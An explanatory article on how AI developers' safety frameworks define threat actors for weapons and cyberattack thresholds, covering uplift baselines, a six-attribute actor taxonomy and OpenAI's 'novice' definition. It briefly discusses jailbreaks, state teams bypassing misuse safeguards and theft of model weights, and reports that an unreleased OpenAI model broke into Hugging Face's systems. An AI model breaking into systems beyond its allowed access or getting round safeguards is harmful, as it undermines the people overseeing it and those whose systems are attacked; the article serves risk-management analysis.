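# How AI developers describe threat actors in their safety frameworks

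## What safety frameworks are and where threat actors appear in them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out in advance which abilities would make one of its models dangerous and what the company would do in response. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve of them. Nearly all cover models that could help with chemical or biological weapons and models that could help with cyberattacks, and half cover models that could take over AI research itself. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) treats them all as one kind of document.

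A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a company publishes with a particular model. It describes what the model can do, how the company tested it, what risks the tests revealed and which safeguards the company added. It also gives the company's evidence on how the rules in its safety framework apply to that model.

Both kinds of document often mention threat actors, meaning any person, group or state that might use, steal or tamper with a model to cause serious harm. Examples include novices, experts, terrorists, criminal gangs and state programmes. They matter because the danger of helping someone depends on who they are. A page of laboratory advice that a professional chemist already knows may be most of what an amateur lacks.

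### If a threshold, then safeguards

Safety frameworks are built around a conditional promise. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and commits to applying them if a model reaches it. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, divides the procedure into two steps. Crossing the threshold calls for closer assessment and better protection, but it doesn't show that the model will do harm where the company means to offer it. The company must then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it.

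Frameworks can also set tiered thresholds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a Tsinghua University master's project that surveys the frameworks, gives the example of a lower threshold that restricts a model to verified users and a higher one that keeps it from public release. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of its hacking ability.

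In practice, deciding whether the "if" has been met takes judgement. Anthropic (2026) admitted, when explaining why it had rewritten its policy, that preset thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company put the stricter safeguards in place as a precaution.

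The same problem arose in November 2026 over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

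Commitments about what happens when a model reaches a threshold have also loosened. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The current version, 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), in force since 8 July, lists for each threshold what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry measures on its own. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that, under the February rewrite, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Thresholds of this kind serve more to state publicly what would be dangerous and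 what should follow than to stop development.

### Who has published a framework

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year, and OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. According to METR, twelve of them had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

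According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight developers had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on devices. Zhang still counted twelve developers with published frameworks in April 2026. Zhang also noted that most developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled after release, have published no account of the threat actors they worry about, and gave DeepSeek and Minimax as examples.

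Developers also revise their frameworks, so a quotation from one needs a date. Anthropic's has gone through nine versions, and METR's *Published company policies* still listed version 3.4 as the latest in November 2026. Zhang's survey listed Magic's framework as being on its first version, from July 2024.

Two reviews question how firmly the frameworks bind companies. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Aviation is a harsh standard for a practice two years old, but they also make a more specific criticism that doesn't depend on that comparison, which is that companies define thresholds with words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The Future of Life Institute's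 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but still judged that frameworks "have weak teeth". Vague wording matters more now that laws in California and the EU rely on these documents.

### What developers use an actor description for

Developers use descriptions of threat actors in these documents to set thresholds and to decide which actors tests should imitate, which ones misuse safeguards must stop, and which ones weight security must stop. A threshold is based on a threat model, an account of who could cause a harm with a model, how they could do it, and what would result. The threshold usually concerns uplift, which is how much more the actor can do with the model than with a stated baseline.

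The choice of baseline can change the measured uplift as much as the choice of actor does. OpenAI's April 2025 framework compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon's February 2025 framework compares it with public research and existing tools such as internet search. Microsoft also counts open-weight models already in circulation. The same person using the same model could show a large uplift over the tools of 2021 and a small one over those of last month. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little to what earlier ones made possible and the total keeps rising, though no single model crosses a threshold.

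Testers also need the description to know whom to imitate. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, which gave one group of novices access to several leading models and another group only internet search. The novices with models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks. If the researchers had recruited virologists, they would have measured how much the models help experts.

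Part of imitating an actor is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, for example by careful prompting, extra tools or further training. In a passage that Zhang quotes, OpenAI aims to "approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", which is hard to do without some idea of who they are. When scoring, testers can count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred, and the right number of attempts also depends on how much time and money the actor has.

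Developers must also decide whom their misuse safeguards need to stop. Someone who tries to misuse a model through the developer's own service has to get past refusals, filters and account bans. They often use a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. Filters that stop a casual attacker may not hold up against a paid team. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding them that was at least as good as all of those outsiders combined. One reason, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to stay ahead of "state-sponsored threat actors with large teams devoted to bypassing our safeguards". The company reported in October that it had met the goal.

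A developer's controls don't help if an actor has the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because whoever holds them can run the model without those controls. So a framework also needs to specify which actors weight security must stop, and these may differ from the actors the controls are meant to stop. In its September 2025 framework, as quoted by Zhang, Google DeepMind argued that the "low to medium resourced actors" who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be as capable of theft as a cybercrime syndicate, so it recommended a fairly modest level of security. The argument works if the people who steal the weights are also the ones who make the weapon, but a syndicate could sell stolen weights to someone who could never have stolen them.

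### The same sentence with two different actors

Take an invented threshold: the model significantly helps X make a known chemical weapon.

One example of a threat actor is a science graduate who works alone, with a few thousand dollars and no experience of toxic chemistry. This person can find plenty of general chemistry online but nobody to explain why a step has failed. A model crosses the threshold once it can give those explanations.

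Defining the threat actor as a science graduate largely determines how to test the model. The company recruits science graduates, gives all of them internet access and half of them the model, and has chemists grade their written plans. Testers try public jailbreaks and perhaps spend a few days developing their own, since that is about what the graduate could manage. Filters that catch most attempts and quick bans are very useful against someone with one or two accounts. The graduate isn't going to break into a data centre, so security for the model weights has to stop opportunists and anyone likely to put stolen weights where the graduate could find them.

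Now suppose X is a state laboratory. It has chemists, equipment and suppliers, and quite possibly the weapon itself, so the adviser that the graduate needed would be no use to it. To help significantly, a model must offer something the laboratory lacks, such as a large saving in time or cost. A model could therefore easily pass the threshold for the graduate but fall well short of the threshold for the laboratory.

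If the threat actor is a state, the company would learn nothing from testing with graduates. It would need people with experience of weapons programmes, most of whom work for governments, and it would have to compare a professional team that has the model with one that doesn't. Testers should probably train the model further on specialist data, because a state could. A state can also employ people full time to look for jailbreaks, open accounts under many names, and ask an intelligence service to steal the weights. Filters that stop a graduate would only inconvenience a state, so the company would have to rely mostly on security against some of the best attackers.

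Real frameworks rarely change only the threat actor from one scenario to the next. Anthropic's has one row for models that help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make non-novel weapons, and another for models that help a well-resourced team develop a novel one. For the first row, Anthropic recommends that the industry use safeguards that are hard to jailbreak reliably and take precautions against opportunistic theft. For the second, it recommends that even well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to succeed, with security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to withstand standard operations by the leading cyber powers. Anthropic's plans for its own models differ much less between the two rows. Both rely on the same set of protections, which the company calls ASL-3, though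 in the second row it would extend them to more uses and share policy advice on the most worrying routes.

A threshold that names a less skilled actor is not always a lower one. For a known weapon, Microsoft's framework of February 2025 rates "some assistance" to an expert with a PhD as medium risk, a meaningful uplift to someone with a STEM education as high, and a significant lowering of the barriers for a low-skilled actor as critical. The risk level rises as skill falls because the model has to supply more of what the person cannot do. The order differs from the invented example because the amount of help differs. It is easier to give an expert some assistance than to give a state laboratory significant help with something it can already do.

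### Labels, attributes and implied actors

Developers name threat actors in three ways. One is by label, such as "terrorists" and "professional hackers", which Zhang found in OpenAI's framework of April 2025. A label indicates something about an actor's motive or trade but very little about ability, since "terrorists" covers both one man working in a kitchen and an organisation with its own chemists.

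Attributes, such as the undergraduate STEM degree in Anthropic's framework, give a tester more information than labels do. The most specific description came in 2024 from Magic, a small developer of coding models. It described a "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor spending 3 months and $1m in compute", which sets out skill, time and money. Attributes can still be loose. A chemist and a software engineer could both have an undergraduate STEM degree, but they would need quite different help to make a weapon. Terms like "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" look like attributes but come without a measure. Zhang reasonably asks what separates medium skill from low, and proposes a scale with six attributes. Some wordings combine a label with an attribute, as when OpenAI puts "novice" in quotation marks and explains it as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

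Other passages describe a harm without saying who would cause it. Google DeepMind's September 2025 cyber threshold refers to "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" without specifying the attacker. Zhang found no description of an actor for either weapons or cyberattacks in the frameworks of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia.

Frameworks that don't name a threat actor usually still imply one. For example, a 2025 version of xAI's framework, since replaced, required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The implied threat actor is anyone who would ask those questions in roughly those words. Outsiders would need to read the questions to tell whether that means a curious student or a trained chemist, but xAI kept the questions in an internal benchmark.

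## Attributes that describe a threat actor

Zhang's scale rates every threat actor on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Technical sophistication means only skill with AI models, so an experienced hacker who has only asked a chatbot questions would rate at the bottom on it but near the top on prior domain knowledge. Operational infrastructure is the equipment and access an actor already has, while financial capacity is what the actor could still buy.

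| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs its own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes model weights directly | Extends what the field can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Knows the concepts, can follow protocols | Some specific expertise, can plan | Carries out work and fixes problems alone | Intuitive mastery |
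| Organisational capacity | One person, or two to four | 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available | Restricted or institutional access | Purpose-built, under own control | Large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1m | $1m–$10m | Over $10m |
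| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | 1 day–1 week | 1 week–1 month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

A profile has one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute. Zhang's first worked example is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone in a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and spends one to six months on the plan. The second is a criminal group of five that has between $50,000 and $1m, wants results within a week and knows little about its targets.

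The researcher and the criminals need different tests, though someone in a hurry might call both "moderately capable". The researcher already has the science and would mostly use a model to plan and to solve practical problems, so Zhang would test with PhD-level biologists. The criminals are short of knowledge, so their test would need to measure whether the model speeds up their research on targets.

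Zhang derived the six attributes from concerns that recurred in earlier work on weapons and cyberattacks. One source was RAND's scale of attackers, which combines headcount, knowledge, equipment, money and time. Another was the Cyber Kill Chain, in which the defence company Lockheed Martin divides a cyberattack into seven stages.

Security analysts also had an earlier vocabulary for attackers. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard format in which companies and governments share information about cyber threats, classifies attackers by type, role and sophistication. It has twelve types, such as criminal, hacker and terrorist, seven roles, such as malware author and sponsor, and seven levels of sophistication: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. Zhang modelled the tiers for technical sophistication on those levels. STIX labels work well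 as tags on a shared report, but a tester can't infer an attacker's budget or number of colleagues from the label "advanced".

*Threat Models* (2024), from the AI security company Irregular, uses a simpler scheme. It ranks cyber attackers by expertise, from non-technical people to nation states, and lists how a model could help each one. A technical non-expert might become able to run a whole attack, while a nation state might find entirely new kinds of attack or run its existing ones on a massive scale. A single ranking is easier to use than six, but this one shifts from describing a person's skill at the lower levels to naming a kind of organisation at the highest human level.

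### Evidence for the tiers

Zhang based the dollar boundaries on where real spending seemed to cluster, then checked them against the prices of computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. The main source is Oftedal's study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms is at the very bottom, with a cost of $75 at most. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, near the top of the third tier. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69m on its sarin programme.

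These figures are good evidence that ordinary terrorism is cheap, but weaker evidence about the attacks that safety frameworks cover, because a weapons programme costs far more than a knife or a home-made bomb. The figures also record what attackers spent, which may be much less than they had. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because so few expensive operations have left any financial record.

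Money may matter more to an attacker who uses AI. Zhang cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers pay for them to generate more text. A test on a small budget could therefore understate what a rich attacker could do with the same model.

For planning times, Zhang uses American terrorism data from Smith and colleagues, who had usable dates for only 272 of 1,360 cases. Planning took up to 20 days in a quarter of those 272 cases, up to 95 days in half and up to 285 days in three-quarters. Zhang gives the interquartile range (the middle half) as 20 to about 95 days, but the paper's quartiles put it at about 20 to 285 days. The top tier starts at six months, so it must contain between a quarter and a half of the cases.

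For hackers, the evidence is dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends inside a system before anyone detects them. The security company Mandiant found a median dwell time of 14 days in 2025. Defenders detected about 42% of intruders within a week and about 12% only after more than six months.

The terrorism data covers preparation before an attack, while dwell time starts only once the hackers have broken in. A group that prepares for a year and is caught on its third day inside would have a dwell time of three days. Dwell time also depends on the victim's alertness as well as the attacker's patience. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources measure different phases of an operation and treats both as rough proxies. The sources support the idea that the time attackers spend on an operation varies from days to years, but they can't establish that a week or six months is the right cutoff.

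The organisational tiers draw on Kilberg's study of 254 cases of terrorist organisation between 1970 and 2007, which sorted groups by whether they had leaders, specialised roles and a central command. Zhang added a bottom tier for individuals and tiny cells, and a top tier for institutions of a hundred or more people. The top tier has no equivalent in the terrorism research, but Zhang cites work by Asal and Rethemeyer that links a terrorist organisation's size and connections to how deadly its attacks are.

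Zhang bases the infrastructure tiers more on reasoning than on data, and puts the boundaries where access, control and scale change. For example, a researcher can use a university laboratory only while the university allows it, so borrowing a laboratory rates lower than owning one.

Researchers disagree about whether weapons programmes depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Zhang relies on work by Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that they do. That argument is one reason for knowledge tiers to separate people who can plan an approach from people who can carry it out and fix what goes wrong.

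Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One case of chemical synthesis is weak evidence about how hard it is to grow a virus. But if their broader argument is right, going from planning to doing is easier than the scale suggests, and a model that only explains things well could be enough to help someone do it.

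### Limits of the taxonomy

The taxonomy has not been peer reviewed. Zhang judged that it met thirteen criteria from a published method for building taxonomies, but none of those criteria tests whether two people would put the same actor in the same tiers.

Zhang's worked examples suggest that companies using the scale could misplace an actor by a tier, since Zhang, who designed it, does so twice. Zhang puts the microbiologist in the second tier for technical sophistication, which requires running one's own copy of a model, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the first tier. Zhang puts the criminal group in the third tier for infrastructure, which requires purpose-built equipment that the group owns, but describes its infrastructure as rented.

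Zhang's scheme leaves out motive because it includes only capacities that would help someone do harm with AI. A university virology department and a state weapons laboratory could therefore have identical profiles. Leaving out motive is reasonable when designing tests, since a correct answer helps a chemist equally whether or not they intend harm. It is a problem when estimating risk, which also depends on how many people with a given profile want to hurt anyone.

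The scheme also leaves out what kind of access the actor has to the model. Zhang wrote it mainly for open-weight models, which everybody can access equally, but access to other models varies a great deal. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to only a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A hacker who got hold of one of those accounts would be more dangerous than the same hacker with an ordinary account, but would get the same six ratings. Some ratings also matter less when access is limited. For example, the ability to change model weights directly is of little use to someone who can't get the weights.

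### How many profiles a description leaves open

Five attributes have five tiers each and infrastructure has four, so the scale allows 12,500 profiles (5⁵ × 4). The number of profiles that fit a developer's description is a rough measure of how much the developer has left unspecified. A description that specifies only the tier of domain knowledge fits 2,500 profiles. Amazon's "a non-subject matter expert" fits more, since it could cover several tiers of knowledge.

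Far fewer profiles fit Magic's example of an undergraduate with three months and $1m of compute. The company worries that this person would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. If the degree fixes domain knowledge, the compute fixes money and the three months fix time, then technical sophistication, organisation and infrastructure can still vary, which leaves 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 profiles. If the undergraduate also works alone, as the wording implies, organisation is fixed too and 5 × 4 = 20 profiles remain.

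Even this description is inexact. A sum of $1m falls on the boundary between the third and fourth tiers for money, and allowing for both gives 40 profiles. It is also debatable which tier of hacking knowledge a computer science degree implies.

The profiles are not equally likely, so the count does not measure probability. Hardly anyone works alone for less than a day with $10m and a set of large laboratories, but that combination counts as one profile, just as a lone amateur with a laptop does. A description that leaves 20 profiles possible could cover more real people than one that leaves 2,500.

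Magic's undergraduate has an unusually large budget compared with the plots in Zhang's evidence. Three months is close to the median planning time for the American plots, but $1m is at least twenty times what nearly all the European plots cost, and slightly more than the 11 September attacks cost. Few undergraduates have that much money. Magic may have wanted a margin of safety, or may have had in mind a student with a rich backer. Outsiders can dispute a specific budget much more easily than the term "well-resourced".

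### Which frameworks describe an actor

Zhang copied the phrases that describe a threat actor for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or for cyberattacks, from the twelve published frameworks as they stood on 21 April 2026. Most of the weapons descriptions concern chemical and biological weapons. Eight developers described an actor for weapons: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All but Anthropic also described one for cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI described no actor in either area.

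In Zhang's table, the word "terrorists" in the weapons column for xAI is almost certainly an error. The xAI entry also contains "N/A", and the OpenAI entry just above it ends with the same word and page number, which were probably repeated by mistake. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version Zhang surveyed, mentions terrorism as a harm but never refers to terrorists. It describes the people who might misuse xAI's models only as "bad actors" or a "malicious actor".

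xAI has since replaced that version. The cyber section of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, mentions "less sophisticated actors", well-resourced ones and state-level adversaries. The weapons section still has only a "malicious actor". With the new xAI text and the other eleven entries as Zhang found them, eight of the twelve developers describe an actor for weapons and eight describe one for cyberattacks.

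OpenAI's entry is still based on the April 2025 text of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which refers to "novice" actors and experts in its weapons thresholds and to "unilateral actors" when it explains the danger of cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the document, but CNA reported that OpenAI was still using the framework's "Critical" rating in November. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which Zhang's survey doesn't include, with its own risk tiers for weapons and cyber offence. Anthropic's entry is also dated, since Zhang quotes version 3.1 and METR lists three later versions.

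The count for cyberattacks includes three doubtful entries. Meta's entry is about how long a task would take teams of human experts, which is a measure of the model's ability and doesn't describe an attacker. Google DeepMind's entry is "well-resourced state actors", but the company doesn't specify an attacker in its cyber threshold. G42's entry is a list of techniques and the phrase "even a determined actor". Without those three, only Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI describe a cyber attacker.

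The next table shows which of the six attributes each framework names, and whether it names them for weapons, cyberattacks or both. Labels such as "terrorists" and "professional hackers" don't count as attributes. Words like "skilled", "expert" and "sophisticated" count as domain knowledge, and "resourced" counts as money, though it could just as well mean equipment. The table leaves out Meta's yardstick.

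| Framework | AI skill | Domain knowledge | Organisation | Equipment | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Feb 2025 | – | both | cyber | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, Apr 2026 | – | weapons | weapons | – | weapons | – |
| G42, Feb 2025 | both | weapons | weapons | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, Sep 2025 | – | – | – | – | both | – |
| Magic, Jul 2024 | – | both | – | – | cyber | cyber |
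| Meta, Apr 2026 | – | weapons | weapons | – | weapons | – |
| Microsoft, Feb 2025 | – | both | – | – | cyber | – |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | – | weapons | – | – | – | – |
| xAI, Jun 2026 | – | cyber | – | – | cyber | – |
| Cohere, Feb 2025; NAVER, Aug 2024; Nvidia, Feb 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Eight of the twelve frameworks describe threat actors by their domain knowledge and six by their money, but only Magic gives an amount. Microsoft writes that testers should extrapolate their elicitation effort to the resources available to threat actors, which is hard to do when "well-resourced" could mean $100,000 or $100m.

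None of the actor descriptions specifies what equipment the actor has, although Meta writes that it considers access to compute, restricted materials and laboratories when it models adversaries. This gap is especially serious for weapons, because two equally skilled biologists would need very different help from a model if one had access to a university laboratory and the other had only a kitchen.

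## Actors in chemical and biological weapons thresholds

Suppose a second-year biology student with a few hundred dollars wants to make a biological weapon. The student has passed introductory courses in biology and chemistry and done supervised laboratory classes. If a model could help this student succeed, OpenAI would almost certainly say that the model had crossed a threshold. Microsoft's rating would depend on whether half a degree counts as a "STEM education". Google DeepMind's description doesn't mention training, and it fits the student only because of the few hundred dollars.

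### OpenAI's "novice"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts assistance as counterfactual if novices can do more with the model than they could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

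OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A laboratory technician or a pharmacist qualifies, but someone who gave up science at school doesn't, even though they would be a novice in the ordinary sense. A software engineer probably doesn't either, because the background has to be relevant. Read literally, the definition also includes a professor of microbiology, but OpenAI presumably means people who have only the basics, because it deals with experts separately.

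The press has sometimes described a less capable person than OpenAI's framework does. Fortune (2025) explained OpenAI's concern about "novice uplift" as a concern that people with limited scientific knowledge could create dangerous weapons. That description fits a history teacher at least as well as a biology student. A model would have to be much better to guide the teacher to a working weapon than to guide the student, so anyone who relied on Fortune's description would expect the High threshold to be harder to reach than it is.

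OpenAI gives examples of the help it has in mind in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Of the framework's three tiers for these weapons, the second repeats the High threshold almost word for word, and the third repeats Critical. At the second tier, OpenAI says, using the model is similar to talking to a specialist. The user gets information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals, and can use it to fix what goes wrong. The student could describe a failed experiment and get the right diagnosis.

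The examples for the lowest tier are similar to those for the second. They include fixing common failures without being asked and giving step-by-step instructions with specific parameters, so a tester can't place a model in the second tier just because it does these things. The placement depends on whether the help is good enough for a novice to succeed, and the examples don't settle how to measure that.

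*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, criticised the High threshold soon after OpenAI published it for being unclear about which capability it covers. The criticism seems fair, since smallpox and a dose of plant toxin large enough to kill one person are both known biological threats. The student might have managed the toxin in 2021 without any help from a model, but might fail at smallpox even with the best model.

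OpenAI probably means something closer to the second case. Its framework covers severe harm, defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but the threshold itself contains no number. The Frontier Governance Framework adds to the ambiguity because it uses the same sentence about novices with a much lower standard of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1bn of damage from one incident. A model that helped novices kill a hundred people at a time would be a serious risk under the Frontier Governance Framework, but it's hard to tell whether it would reach High under the first framework.

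It's also unclear how many novices have to succeed. A model might enable only the most gifted student in a hundred to make a weapon, or it might enable half of them. OpenAI's explanation of the threshold suggests that this number matters. The company is worried that terrorist attacks by "non-state actors" would become more likely and more frequent, and frequency depends partly on how many people can carry one out. A model that enabled half of the students would therefore be much worse than one that enabled one in a hundred, but even the latter wouldn't be safe, since there are a great many biology students.

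The word "create" is also ambiguous. A student who has grown a small amount of a pathogen has arguably created a threat, but still has no way to spread it. If "create" covers only this first step, a model could reach the High threshold without being able to help with the rest of an attack.

### The tools of 2021

OpenAI chose a baseline from just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the student in the comparison has search engines, textbooks and scientific papers but no modern chatbot.

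The choice of date fits how OpenAI decides which dangers to track. One of its five criteria is that the danger must be "net new", meaning that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the same outcome. OpenAI counts scale, cost and the threat actor as part of the outcome. State laboratories have made nerve agents for decades, so if one makes a nerve agent with a model's help, the outcome isn't net new unless the model makes the work much cheaper or lets the laboratory produce far more. If the student makes one, the outcome is net new because the threat actor is different.

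The High threshold pairs novices with known weapons and the Critical threshold pairs experts with novel ones because experts could already make some known weapons in 2021. Helping experts make those weapons adds less danger than helping someone who couldn't have made them before.

A fixed date also prevents the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. Suppose, hypothetically, that the student had a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and three successive models raise it to 3%, 5% and 7%. A company that compared each model only with the previous one would see a rise of two percentage points each time and might never notice a problem. Comparing the third model with the 2021 tools would show a rise of six points.

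The drawback of OpenAI's baseline is that a company running a trial with biology students today can't give the control group the internet of 2021. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and five more years of research are online. A control group with ordinary internet access would therefore have more help than the baseline allows, and the trial would understate the uplift relative to that baseline. Testers could block AI tools and recent pages, but the students would still remember what they had already learned from chatbots.

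The student in OpenAI's comparison has "unlimited access" to journals and specialist software, though a real student couldn't pay for all of them. This makes the baseline unrealistically strong and the model's contribution look smaller. OpenAI doesn't explain in the threshold whether "tools" include a paid consultant or a commercial laboratory that does experiments to order.

The choice of baseline matters more as freely available models improve. In August 2025, according to Zhang, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge in biology, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. On that test, at least, a closed model would have added very little for a student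 who could download an open-weight one. Microsoft would therefore find little uplift, because its baseline includes open-weight models. OpenAI would count all of the help as uplift, because its baseline is 2021, before any of these models existed.

I'd expect the gap between those two answers to keep growing, whatever happens to the student.

### From novices to experts

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. The first is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI gives the example of a threat comparable to a new "CDC Class A" agent. It explains this term, which comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a germ that spreads easily and has high mortality. OpenAI estimates that such a weapon could kill millions of people.

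OpenAI defines "novice" in the threshold but not "expert". The term covers a professor of virology with a high-security laboratory and a dozen staff, and arguably also someone who finished a doctorate last month and has no laboratory. A model might give both people the same advice but enable only the professor to act on it.

A model also reaches Critical if, once someone connects it to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. The threat actor could then be anyone with the right equipment. Even the student or the history teacher would qualify without knowing any biology, provided they had access to an automated laboratory. None of the frameworks specifies what equipment the actor has.

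This level barely covers chemical weapons. Its example of a novel threat is a biological agent, and the automated route covers only biological threats. OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests, because it considers biological weapons potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both biological and chemical weapons. It would therefore infer a chemistry student's chances of making a chemical weapon with a model's help from how well the model helps with biology. This is reasonable if models improve at both subjects together, but the tests could miss a model that is unusually strong in chemistry.

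The two thresholds also leave out an expert who uses a model to make a known weapon more quickly. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI puts minor uplift for experts, or lower barriers for them, in the lowest tier. Microsoft gives this kind of help its own level, rated medium risk. OpenAI's approach follows from its interest in net new dangers, but a model could save a small group of trained chemists months of work that might otherwise have deterred them.

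When OpenAI places a model at High, the level for novices, it must secure the model and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it to the public. At Critical, the level for experts, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Axios reported the rewrite on 18 August 2026, when most of the Preparedness Framework dated from 2023. OpenAI had just found that its upcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

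OpenAI's own announcement on the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was about these problems and had nothing to do with biology students. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework so that monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security would work together during both training and release. It didn't propose new wording for chemical or biological weapons.

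OpenAI's April 2025 wording, including its definition of a novice, seems to have stayed the same through the autumn, though the available sources don't prove this. On 27 October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used that version to explain what Critical means. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, explains how the company contains and monitors models at each stage from research to release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a later system card in which OpenAI rates two new models High for biological and chemical capabilities.

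Thezvi's comments on that card also show how hard it is for an outsider to tell when models move from helping novices to helping experts. The new models did slightly worse than earlier ones on the High-level biology tests and slightly better on the Critical-level ones. Thezvi thought the new models probably didn't deserve a Critical rating but wasn't sure.

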